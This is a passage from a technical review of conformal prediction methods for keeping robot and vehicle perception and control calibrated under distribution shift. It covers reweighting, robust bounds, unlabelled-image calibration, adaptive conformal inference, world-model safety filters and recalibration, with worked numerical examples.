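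Chenni and colleagues recovered most of the lost coverage without labels for the real photographs. They trained software to repaint the computer-generated images in the style of the laboratory photographs, then calibrated on the result. At the 90% target, coverage rose to between 92.4% and 93.6%, and silent failures fell to about 3%. The method works if repainting leaves the spacecraft's shape and position alone, so the old labels stay correct. It also needs photographs from the new conditions in advance. The sets became much less precise, and in the example images the typical radius of the region around each point grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

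Taylor and colleagues' test on BDD100K is the closest to a vehicle driving into darkness. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed far more than the permitted 20% of objects at night. Setting thresholds separately for the night conditions brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would leave little room to drive if a planner treated them all as obstacles.

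Some tests described as shifts use calibration data that matches the test data. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on BDD100K, then calibrated and tested their basic method on another driving dataset, CODA. Coverage was 72%, close to the 74% on BDD100K and well above the guaranteed 60%. This supports the claim that conformal prediction works with a model outside its training conditions, but it provides no evidence that a threshold from one place works in another.

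### Differences between tasks and detectors

Darkness harms some vision systems more than others. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a task in which a network identifies the kinds of object in images from BDD100K. The network did slightly better on images taken outside daytime than on a mixture of daytime and other images. By contrast, earlier studies cited in *WILDS* found that networks did worse at locating or outlining objects outside daytime.

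The task may explain part of the difference. A network can tag an image correctly after finding one of its ten cars, while a detector has to find all ten. The training data also matter, because about half of the training images in the *WILDS* test were taken outside daytime, so the network had already been trained on dark scenes.

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) shows how much this familiarity helps. Xu trained the same detector, YOLOv5s, on several sets of 40,000 BDD100K images and tested it only at night. He scored it by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The detector scored 31.8% when trained on day images alone, 41.9% when 5,000 of them were replaced with night images, and 45.5% with an even split. The first 5,000 night images therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain from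 an even split. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how much coverage a calibrated version would have lost.

Calibration in new conditions also depends on the choice of detector. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detectors by expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. The error stayed at or below 0.03 for YOLO detectors in clear weather, rain, fog, snow and darkness, but for Faster R-CNN, an older design, it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Good calibration does not protect against missed objects, however, because an undetected object has no confidence score to check. Taylor and colleagues' detector, also from the YOLO family, missed around a third of the objects at night.

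### Four outcomes for a run

A change in the environment can affect coverage and safety separately, so there are four possible outcomes. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | The run is safe | The run includes a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage stays on target** | Grey gravel gives way to brown gravel with the same rocks and grip. The network's errors stay the same. | Frost covers the ground. The detector finds rocks as reliably as before, but the rover slides into one. |
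| **Coverage falls below target** | At dusk, the detector misses boulders on the hillsides. The route follows an empty lake bed. | Low sun makes deep mud shine like dry sand. The detector labels it as firm, and the shortest route crosses it. |

In the frost case, safety depends on stopping distance. For a vehicle with locked wheels on level ground, this is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ measures grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 m/s, the vehicle stops in about 1.8 m on a dry surface with μ = 0.7, and in about 12.7 m on ice with μ = 0.1. If its detector finds every rock from 8 m away, the vehicle stops easily on dry ground, but on ice it hits the rock. The vehicle has to drive more slowly on ice, because the detector already finds every rock and more calibration images of frosty ground would not help.

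The rover on the lake bed has the opposite problem. Its perception has failed, but a count of violations would not reveal it. Binny and Dixit's three simulated vehicles came close to this outcome after a single calibration, with many predictions outside their margins but few collisions. A vehicle can keep such a record only while its perception errors lie away from its path. If the rover's next goal is across the hillside, it will drive among boulders that the same detector, in the same light, has left off its map.

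## Guarantees for a shift that is known or bounded

Engineers can correct a detector's calibration for a new site before the rover drives there, but they must know something about how the site differs. Depending on the method, they need to know how common each kind of image will be, know how large the shift can get, or have unlabelled photographs of the site.

### Reweighting the calibration images

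Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019 to correct for covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but each image keeps its meaning. The method weights each calibration image x by its density ratio,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) measures how common such images were during calibration and q(x) how common they are at the new site. The new image gets a weight too, attached to an infinite score because its true score is unknown. The threshold is then the lowest score at which the calibration images up to that score hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

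The earlier mission runs entirely at night, with 900 day images and 100 night images for calibration. The density ratio is 0 for day and 1/0.1 = 10 for night. The night images have a total weight of 1,000, and the new image adds 10. Reaching 90% of 1,010 takes 91 night images, so the threshold is the 91st smallest night score. Coverage at night is again at least 90%, without any labeled images from the new site.

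Now suppose the mission is entirely on snow, and only 2 of the 1,000 calibration images show any. The density ratio for snow is 500. The two snow images and the new image each have a weight of 500, so a third of the total weight is on the new image, whose score the method treats as infinite. No finite threshold can reach 90%, and every prediction set contains every label. At α = 0.1, the method needs at least nine snow images for a finite threshold. With none, the ratio's denominator is zero, and the calibration data provide no information about the mission. The method therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of image at the new site must have had some chance of appearing during calibration.

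Engineers rarely know the density ratio, and an estimate can hide a lack of overlap. If the calibration images include pale sand but no snow, the estimate for a shift to snow may put nearly all the weight on the sand images. The resulting threshold looks normal but is based on errors on sand.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) tests weighting by estimated ratios, with a coverage target of 90%. Weighting raised average coverage from 78.7% to 84.0% on the mildest corruptions in ImageNet-C, and from 29.8% to 48.2% on the most severe. Badly corrupted photographs resemble almost no clean ones, so the two sets overlap little. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, weighting raised coverage at new camera sites only from 79.6% to 80.3%.

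### Allowing for every shift up to a limit

Robust conformal prediction sets a threshold that keeps its coverage for every distribution within a radius ρ of the calibration distribution (the ambiguity set). Engineers choose ρ, but they don't need to know which images will become more common.

A shift of ρ in total variation distance lowers coverage by at most ρ, as the previous section showed, so engineers add ρ to the coverage they calibrate for. To keep 90% coverage under a shift of 0.05, they calibrate at 95%. With 99 calibration images, this moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. At ρ = 0.09 the threshold is the largest score, and from ρ = 0.10 on it is infinite, so the prediction set includes every possible answer.

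More calibration data cannot raise this limit. If a tenth of the new images can have arbitrarily high scores, a threshold has to admit every label to guarantee 90% coverage. The limit is lower for stricter targets, and a detector that needs 99% coverage can only withstand shifts below 0.01.

Knowing which images will become common is much more useful than knowing only how far the distribution moves. The night mission is a distance of 0.63 from its calibration data, far beyond the limit for a 90% target, so robust conformal prediction would return every label. Weighting corrected for the same shift using the 91st smallest night score.

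Cauchois and colleagues (2024) use f-divergences, a family of measures that average some function of the density ratio over the old data. For the chi-squared divergence, the function is (w − 1)². An event with probability β at the old site then has a probability of at least

β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

at the new one. To keep 90% coverage, engineers raise β until this expression equals 0.9. A radius of 0.05 requires calibration at about 94.9%, and a radius of 1 at about 99.2%. Given enough data, the threshold stays finite at any radius, because an event that was rare at the old site can become only so common at the new one. But the ambiguity set leaves out any site with images that could never have appeared during calibration, since the chi-squared divergence to such a site is infinite. Snow defeats this method too, if engineers measure the divergence between images.

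### Small changes everywhere, large changes in a few places

A lower sun may change every image slightly, while a few images show something completely new. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe such shifts with two numbers. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of cases may change without limit. The threshold that covers the worst case is

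Quant(1 − α + ρ) + ε,

where Quant(0.92), for example, is the score that 92% of calibration cases do not exceed. Setting ε to zero gives the total variation method, and the threshold again becomes useless once ρ reaches α.

With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, engineers with 99 calibration images take the 92nd smallest score and add 0.1. If that score is 0.72, the threshold is 0.82, and the prediction set includes every label the network gives a probability of at least 0.18.

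In theory, engineers can derive ε from a physical limit on how much the images change. If the pixels change by at most u, and the score changes by at most k for each unit of change, then ε = ku. Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to photographs and handwritten digits and replaced up to 5% of the labels with wrong ones. Estimating k over all possible images gave a very loose bound, so they used k = 2 instead. Their method's coverage stayed on target in every test, while standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise grew. But they chose k = 2 from experience with these datasets, so the result doesn't prove that a known noise level leads to a valid threshold.

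On iWildCam, they calibrated with images from familiar camera sites and tested at other sites, where the background, vegetation, lighting and mix of animals differed. They tried a grid of values for ε and ρ. The pairs that gave exactly 90% coverage produced sets containing about 7 of the 182 classes. But they found those pairs by checking coverage on labelled test images, so the experiment shows only that suitable values exist. They leave the problem of estimating those values in advance to future work.

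### Calibrating with unlabelled images

A drone or an earlier mission might supply unlabelled photographs of the new site. The score of each image's true label is unknown, but the network can compute the score of every possible label, and the true label's score must be one of these.

Correia and Louizos use this fact to bracket the unknown distribution between the distributions of each image's lowest and highest scores. From these two extremes, they compute an upper bound on the coverage gap, the difference in coverage between old and new images, averaged over all values of α. They then adjust the weights of the calibration images to minimize this bound. In a second version, the extremes are the scores of a label drawn from the network's probabilities and a label drawn at random. This bracket usually contains the true distribution but isn't guaranteed to.

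The method allows both the mix of images and their meaning to change, but it provides no guarantee for the particular α the engineers chose. The bound is often loose, and Correia and Louizos warn that the new weights can make coverage worse if there is little or no shift.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study a more direct approach. The network labels the new images itself, and the engineers calibrate as if these pseudo-labels were true. The analysis assumes that each class remains as common as before and that images of a class change only by a limited amount. Coverage is then at least

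1 − α − L − K·D,

where L is the network's loss on the old images, D is the average distance that images of a class have moved, and K limits how fast the network's confidence changes with the image. L counts each wrong answer as 1 and each narrowly correct one as a fraction.

This bound is below the target whenever the network makes errors. The network chooses the label with the best score, so the pseudo-labels make its predictions look better than they are and the threshold is too low. With the score used in the paper, a set normally contains one label or none, and coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy.

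Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the pseudo-label with a random label whenever the network is uncertain. Random labels tend to have worse scores, which raises the threshold. The engineers use labelled images from the old site to set the level of uncertainty above which they use a random label. Using random labels this way never lowers coverage compared with plain pseudo-labels, but it doesn't guarantee that coverage reaches the target. On photographs with 100 classes and a mild shift, the proven minimum coverage was about 36%, while measured coverage was 93%.

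The table gives the measured coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The first three rows are tests of the random-label version of the optimal transport method. The others are tests of pseudo-calibration with random labels, under a shift that combined random changes in contrast and brightness with small displacements and noise. The last column gives the results of calibration on labelled images from the new conditions.

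| Test | Target | No correction | Unlabelled new images | Labelled new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera sites, 182 classes | 90% | 79.6% (24) | 88.2% (46) | 90.0% (52) |
| Mildly corrupted photographs, 1,000 classes | 90% | 78.7% (2.7) | 94.8% (29) | 89.8% (11) |
| Severely corrupted photographs, 1,000 classes | 90% | 29.8% (3.3) | 84.0% (266) | 89.7% (339) |
| Small photographs, 10 classes, moderate shift | 80% | 51.5% (0.9) | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
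| Small photographs, 100 classes, strong shift | 80% | 56.0% (5.0) | 86.1% (25) | 79.7% (17) |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes, strong shift | 80% | 23.9% (0.4) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |

Pseudo-calibration on unlabelled images recovered much of the lost coverage, but coverage often ended up well above or below the target. Much of the growth in set size comes from the network, not the correction. On severely corrupted photographs, the network could no longer tell the classes apart, so even calibration with true labels needed sets of 339 of the 1,000 classes to reach 90% coverage. But pseudo-calibration can also make the sets much larger. Averaged over a range of corruptions of the same kind of photograph, its sets contained 508 classes, compared with 145 for labelled calibration.

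The animal photographs required 52 classes here, compared with 7 in the test by Aolaritei and colleagues. Both teams' scores depend only on the probability the network gives a label, so the difference probably comes from the networks or the test images.

The most dangerous failure occurred with the handwritten digits, where the set contained the network's guess but not the true digit in about 47% of cases. The calibration replaces only uncertain guesses with random labels, so a confident error counts as evidence that the network is right. A rover's network that confidently labels water as firm ground would pass this calibration.

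### Generating calibration data for the present conditions

To protect a whole run, engineers have to connect the corrected sets to a controller. *When Environments Shift* does this for a vehicle that drives among moving obstacles and can measure how conditions such as traffic density or visibility change. Engineers collect prediction errors at several values of the measured condition and train a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, to produce typical errors for any value. On the road, the vehicle measures the condition, generates errors for that value and calibrates on them. It then adds a margin for the difference between generated and real errors, and plans a path that avoids the enlarged regions around the obstacles.

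If the radius is large enough to account for the generator's inaccuracy, and the planner finds a permitted path at every step, the vehicle avoids all collisions throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

The researchers tested this with δ = 0.1 in a simulator called ORCA, where a vehicle shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The measured parameter was the obstacles' average sideways speed, so the experiment did not test visibility. They created ten environments in which the obstacles headed for increasingly different goals, and trained the generator on five of them. Four of the other five lay between training environments.

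When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, calibrating on a single fixed environment led to frequent collisions, and calibrating on generated data without the extra margin led to some. With the margin, the vehicle was almost perfectly safe and coverage held at 90% in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for the uncorrected versions too, even where their coverage had dropped, so feedback made up for part of the calibration error.

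Computing each step took less than 500 milliseconds with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone. The simulation advanced 125 milliseconds per step, so a physical vehicle might need a faster generator.

### A monitor over a learned policy

The shield that Beirami and Islam placed over the F-16's learned throttle policy, described in the first section, is a conformal monitor. It checks a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time.

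The policy was trained and the monitor calibrated under normal conditions, and the task was then made harder in stages without retraining. The hardest stage used a different aerodynamic model and added a throttle limit, sensor noise, a delay and a sudden change in the target speed. The requirement also became stricter at each stage, so the results reflect both the shift and the stricter requirement. The table shows the share of 20 runs that violated the requirement.

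| Conditions | Permitted error | Policy alone | With limited throttle changes | With conformal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild stress | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate stress | 3% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Strong stress | 2% | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Under strong stress, the gap between the conformal monitor and the policy alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the monitor and the simpler shield (one violation against five) could easily be. That shield only limits how quickly the throttle can change, and the conformal monitor has the same limit built in, so part of the monitor's success may come from smoother control rather than from the calibrated error.

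Beirami and Islam mention that engineers can enlarge the error bound to allow for a shift measured by an f-divergence. But this step is optional in their algorithm, and they report no radius for the stress tests, so the results do not correspond to a shift of a stated size.

### Error bounds that grow with distance from the data

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give up the single radius and let the bound depend on where the robot is. Their network predicts how a robot will move, so the errors are errors of motion rather than perception. Each calibration point gets the weight

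w_i = b^(d_i),

where d_i is its distance from the planned state and command, and b is a constant of at most 1. The new point has a weight of 1 at an infinite score, as in weighted conformal prediction.

With b = 0.5, α = 0.1 and 99 calibration points at the planned state, the threshold is the 90th smallest error score. If all the points are 3 units from the planned state, each has a weight of only 1/8 and the threshold rises to the 97th smallest score. At 4 units, the new point holds about 14% of the total weight, which is more than α, so the threshold is infinite. The robot can go some distance outside the familiar region, but the allowance for error grows until no plan is possible. A second network estimates the size and direction of the error at each state, so the bound also widens where the motion model is poor.

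The planner uses system-level synthesis, which chooses a path and a feedback controller together and computes a tube containing every position the robot could reach if errors stay within their bounds. A union bound over the steps then limits the chance that any error exceeds its bound during the plan. If a 5% limit is split equally over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and a finite threshold requires calibration points with a total weight of at least 399 near every planned state. Srinivasan and colleagues report that, in simulations of a car and a quadcopter, this method was safer than using a fixed error bound or none, especially away from the training data.

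The shift still lowers the guaranteed probability, by a term that depends on how much the errors at the calibration points differ from those at the new state. This term is small if the error changes smoothly with the robot's state and command, which is often a reasonable assumption for motion. It is harder to justify for camera images, because a shadow and a pool can have nearly the same pixels, and the same rock looks very different at noon and at dusk.

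### Where the radius comes from

The main objection to all these bounds is that someone has to state the size of the shift for a place nobody has visited. *When Environments Shift* acknowledges that the radius cannot be known without prior information and proposes several ways to obtain it.

With a few runs from the new conditions, engineers can estimate the radius directly or calculate a bound from the generator's error on a small sample. If they have no data from those conditions, they can pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen. Otherwise, they can adjust the radius by experience, as control engineers do with other safety margins.

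These proposals work best where labels are easy to get. A vehicle can record a pedestrian's true path in a few seconds, but someone has to inspect the ground to find out whether a dark patch was wet. If labelled runs from the new site exist, engineers could also calibrate on them directly, and at α = 0.1 nine runs are enough for a finite threshold. A radius estimated from so few runs may well be too small, but the theorem requires a true upper limit. Borrowing data from similar conditions assumes that nothing changes abruptly between them, but a temperature drop of one degree can freeze wet ground.

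Aolaritei and colleagues also derive the lowest coverage that an installed threshold can have under a given shift. For example, a detector calibrated at 97% keeps at least 90% coverage under any total variation shift up to 0.07. Before a mission, engineers can therefore calculate how much change the detector withstands instead of guessing how much will occur, but they still don't know whether the new site stays within that limit.

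### Larger sets and blocked paths

A larger radius around each obstacle is safer only if it leaves the robot a path. Suppose a rover 1 m wide has to pass between two people standing 3 m apart. A radius of 0.8 m around each person leaves a gap of 1.4 m, which is wide enough. Adding 0.3 m to each radius to allow for a possible shift leaves 0.8 m, which is too narrow. The collision guarantee in *When Environments Shift* assumes that a permitted path exists at every step. The paper's corridor with two obstacles left enough room, but a crowd might not.

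A cautious monitor can slow a system down even when it blocks nothing. When Beirami and Islam lowered the F-16's target speed under normal conditions, the policy settled at the new speed in 2.3 seconds on its own and in 6.3 seconds with the conformal monitor.

A hazard map has the same difficulty. To keep the expected share of missed hazard under 10% with a total variation shift of 0.05, engineers have to calibrate for 5%, so the map marks more ground. A shield that forbids marked ground would stop the rover once marked ground blocked every route. COPPOL's policy, which has no such shield, would look for the crossing with the lowest penalty, and it could not distinguish a false alarm from a lake using the map.

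## Adapting, recalibrating or stopping during operation

Engineers who can't predict how a new site will differ can still respond to what happens there. The rover can adjust its threshold after each error, the engineers can recalibrate with labels from the site, or the rover can stop. All three responses depend on information that arrives during operation, possibly too late.

### A threshold that moves after every miss

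Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate with a working rate α_t that changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set at step t missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, α is the target, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises the rate by 0.001, so nine correct sets cancel one miss.

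The long-run bound makes no assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the set includes every label, so the next step can't be a miss and the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next step is a miss and the rate falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates over T steps gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

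where α₁ is the starting value. With α₁ = α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.91/10 = 0.091, so the bound allows an average miss rate of about 0.19. This figure is larger than necessary because the formula also covers sets that are too cautious. The working rate starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.01, which leaves room for at most 11 misses beyond the expected 100. The same proof therefore limits the miss rate to about 0.11.

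Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would vary each day. During the 2008 financial crisis, the forecast ranges with a fixed rate failed to cover the swings in the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage. Here the forecaster learns the true value the next day and can continue after a mistake.

### Why an average is weak protection for a run

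*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that if arbitrary shifts are possible, the adaptive method offers only a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the stream of data. This bound limits the share of steps with a miss, whereas a safety guarantee has to limit the share of runs with any failure. For example, 100 misses in a row and 900 correct sets give an average miss rate of 10% over 1,000 steps. But if a single miss can put the rover in a lake, the run can end long before the average recovers.

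The update rule can leave the rover with its smallest prediction sets just as the ground becomes difficult. Suppose the rover spends 900 steps on ground so easy that its sets stay correct even as they shrink. The working rate climbs from 0.1 to 1.0 over those steps. The rover then reaches ground where the network is badly wrong, and 100 misses bring the rate back to 0.1.

Even without the easy stretch, the method reacts slowly. From a working rate of 0.1, it can take 12 misses before the sets include everything. At 5 m/s and ten images per second, the rover travels 6 m in that time. A larger γ shortens the delay, but the sets then swing between very large and very small. With γ = 0.1, two misses are enough. No setting prevents the first miss, because only a miss can make the sets larger.

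### How a robot learns that it was wrong

To compute err_t, the rover needs the true label soon after each prediction. That label is easy to get when the rover predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their method depends on such feedback and give the example of a legged robot that can check its assessment of the terrain by walking over it.

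Entering a lake is itself a safety violation. If a rover learns whether ground is safe only by entering it, every miss of deep water it records is an accident. It also never checks the ground it avoids, so it can't discover that a patch it marked as unsafe was safe.

A sensor that works at close range can solve part of this problem. If the camera fails to detect a rock from 10 m away and a laser scanner detects it from 3 m, the rover can record the camera's error without hitting the rock. The scanner is less useful for deep mud that looks firm, because the mud's surface has the same shape as solid ground.

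### Switching to a cautious policy

Huang and colleagues used adaptive calibration to switch between two reinforcement-learning policies for a simulated car. The cautious policy received a penalty for collisions, and the other also received a reward for speed. A network predicted how close the nearest vehicle would be three steps ahead, with higher numbers meaning closer. The system added an error margin to this prediction and adjusted the margin after every step to aim for 90% coverage. If the total exceeded a fixed limit, the cautious policy drove.

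Each run took place on a four-lane road with 50 other cars and ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The researchers trained the policies at 20 to 30 m/s and tested them with higher top speeds. The table gives averages over 500 runs. The middle row shows a single policy that received the prediction and its error margin as inputs during training.

| Policy | 20–30 m/s: duration | Speed | 20–40 m/s: duration | Speed | 20–50 m/s: duration | Speed |
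|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s | 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s | 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s | 36.0 m/s |
| Policy trained with the margin as input | 32.2 s | 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s | 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s | 34.0 m/s |
| Switching rule | 38.7 s | 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s | 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s | 25.3 m/s |

The vehicle went longest without a collision under the switching rule, partly because it drove more slowly. In a separate comparison with a top speed of 40 m/s, it drove faster with this rule than with five other ways of deciding when to switch, at the same level of safety. But some runs in the last test still ended in a collision, as the average time of 34.9 seconds shows.

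The trained policy made poor use of the error margin. Huang and colleagues suggest that it encountered only small margins in training, where conditions were familiar, and so never learned how to respond to large ones. Adding penalties for large margins did not help. For a rover, this means that giving a learned policy a calibrated uncertainty estimate is not enough to make it drive cautiously on new terrain.

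The formal guarantee covers prediction errors. In any window of W steps, the miss rate is at most

α + (B + η)/(ηW),

where B is the largest possible error score and η is the step size. With η equal to a tenth of B, as in the experiments, the extra term is 11/W. A window of 100 steps may therefore contain 21 misses, and a window of 12 steps may consist entirely of misses.

Another result, meant for policies that influence their own data, requires the policy to be "eventually safe". Whenever the margin stays above some level for enough steps, the prediction error rate over those steps must fall below the target. Huang and colleagues say that the switching rule meets this condition by design. That is plausible where slowing down makes prediction easier, but in darkness predictions may be no better under a cautious policy than under a fast one. Even when the condition holds, the result limits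 the long-run rate of wrong predictions but does not limit collisions.

They also tested the idea on a Unitree Go1, the four-legged robot from the earlier chair experiments. A network predicted when the robot's camera-based positioning would fail, and the robot slowed down when the risk was high. Overall, it followed three test paths more accurately than a version without the error margin, though it usually took slightly longer. Coverage stayed above the 80% target in the runs shown, but each condition had only three repetitions. The robot could get the feedback it needed without danger because the camera emitted a signal when it failed.

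### Keeping a robot safe while it learns

A physical robot that learns by reinforcement needs protection starting with its first episode. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) combines adaptive calibration with a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge of the safe region. The robot learns a model of its own motion and uses it to predict how much room each action leaves within this limit. Adaptive calibration sets a margin for errors in that prediction, and a filter picks the action closest to the planned one that stays within the limit by at least that margin.

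The tests simulated a mobile robot that had to avoid an obstacle and a pendulum that had to stay upright. The researchers ran the learning process 10 times on each task, for 50 episodes each time, and report that the system never left the safe region, while versions without the margin did.

The theorem states that each allowed action satisfies the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − α. Its proof relies on ordinary conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable errors. Exchangeability can't be assumed here, because the motion model changes as the robot learns and the robot's actions determine what data it collects. Adaptive calibration doesn't require exchangeability, but its guarantee holds only on average over time, so the theorem's guarantee for each step does not follow. Even if every step had that guarantee, the α = 0.05 used in the tests would allow an average of 15 breaches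 in a 300-step episode, though a breach doesn't always take the robot out of the safe region.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they involve no perception. The robot has access to its exact position after every step and can compute the error of its last prediction immediately. It also needs a set of safe data before learning starts.

### Checking a world model against the next image

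A newer method extends adaptive calibration to robots that act on camera images. A world model is a network that condenses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change after an action. Engineers can train a safety filter on these predictions, but the filter intervenes too late if the predictions are too optimistic.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the prediction error at every step:

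e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖,

where ẑ_t is the predicted latent state and z_t is the one the network infers once the next image arrives. Adaptive conformal inference converts recent errors into a radius. The filter then considers all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. If that value is too low, a separate safety policy takes over. Very large radii would include states that make no physical sense, so the researchers cap the radius at a value set on earlier runs.

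Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + r_T, with r_T = (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

Here λ is the step size, α_traj is the share of steps in a run on which the error may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the chance that a new run breaks that limit. In the simulated tests, α was 0.2, α_traj was 0.1, α_cal was 0.05 and λ was 0.05. By the theorem, the error in a 100-step run therefore exceeds the radius on no more than 47% of steps, with probability at least 95%. The settings for the physical robot give a limit of 62%, with probability 75%.

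The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. The adaptive part would hold for any data, but the cap depends on past runs and may be too small in new conditions. Cao and Bansal note that the filter can break exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. They state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

The experiments show why the choice of error signal matters. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. The car crashed when it used either of two other filters, UNISafe and ACoFi. UNISafe relied on disagreement between several networks, but the networks all made much the same wrong prediction. ACoFi checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with each other, and they were, because they came from the same faulty model. The new filter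 used the difference between the predicted and inferred states, which rose as soon as the car entered the area, and steered the car away from the obstacle.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the model's timing or delayed its images, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe caused fewer failures, but it often stalled before completing the task. A second test used recordings of a physical arm throwing a tomato into a bin, with 20 successful and 20 failed attempts in each of three conditions. With images ten steps out of date, the new filter rescued about twice as many failed attempts as the best alternative.

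The check needs no human labels, but both states it compares come from the same network. If standing water looks like firm ground in every image, the network can correctly predict the next image's latent state while the rover drives into the water. The method is better suited to detecting slipping wheels and delayed images, which make the observation visibly differ from the prediction.

ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts the filter's safety threshold after each step. In the long run, it guarantees that the network's estimate of safety stays above a chosen margin for at least a share 1 − α of the steps taken under the task policy. According to the paper, the guarantee applies to the whole deployment, with early tasks calibrating the filter for later ones. It therefore doesn't rule out a failure that ends the deployment during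 an early task, such as a rover sinking.

Adaptation can also be less safe than a fixed precaution. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports one set of tests in which a robust filter kept more episodes safe than the adaptive one.

### Recalibrating with labels from the new site

Engineers can restore the ordinary guarantee directly if they have labelled images from the new site. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics. Conformal prediction met its coverage targets on new images from those clinics but missed them on images from two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the two other clinics brought coverage back to its targets.

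The method worked because the researchers could draw the 1,000 images from the same collection as the test images, which made the two sets exchangeable. They warn that repeating this for every clinic could be a very large burden, and they ask whether the extra labels would be better used to improve the network. Restored coverage may also have little practical value when there are only two possible answers, because a set containing both "tumour" and "no tumour" always includes the correct answer but doesn't show which one it is.

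Collecting new calibration data can be dangerous for a robot because it has to travel to the places it labels, whereas a pathologist can label a picture of a tumour safely. If the robot avoids everything that looks dangerous, its new calibration set will contain very few hazards.

This can go badly wrong with COPPOL's calibration rule. Suppose the rover surveys the new site carefully and collects 99 images, all showing safe ground. Images without hazards count as zero loss, so the average loss is zero at every λ, and with α = 0.1 the rule requires only that 1/100 be at most 0.1. It therefore selects λ = 0, at which the map marks a pixel as hazardous only if the network is completely certain, so almost no pixels would be marked.

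The survey must therefore include hazards in the same proportion as the later mission, and someone has to identify them from a safe position. A person could test the ground with a pole, or a drone could carry a sensor that measures water depth. The images have to match the views the policy will encounter, and they should come from many places instead of a single drive. If the survey takes all afternoon and the mission starts at dusk, the light will have changed.

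### Refusing unfamiliar ground

A rover that can't obtain labels can still avoid ground that differs from its training data. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that does this for off-road robots. One network predicts traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. A second estimates how common the terrain's features were in the training data. If that estimate falls below a threshold, the system treats the terrain as unfamiliar and the planner avoids it.

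The researchers trained the system on data from one forest and tested it in a simulation of another. Avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the share of runs that reached the goal by as much as 30%, though stricter thresholds led to longer journeys. They also tested a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, after training on five minutes of walking data. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area. The robot completed three round trips without help when it checked for unfamiliar terrain, but without this check it sometimes got stuck and a person had to steer it out.

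These results are about reaching a goal, and the best-performing planner penalized unfamiliar terrain but could still enter it. If engineers set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the training data, the system also rejects about 5% of familiar terrain, but they still don't know how much unfamiliar terrain it accepts. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail if lighting or seasonal changes make the test environment look too different from the training environment, because it depends on another network to identify grass, bushes and other surfaces. If that network labels snow as gravel, the later check receives the wrong label and detects nothing unusual.

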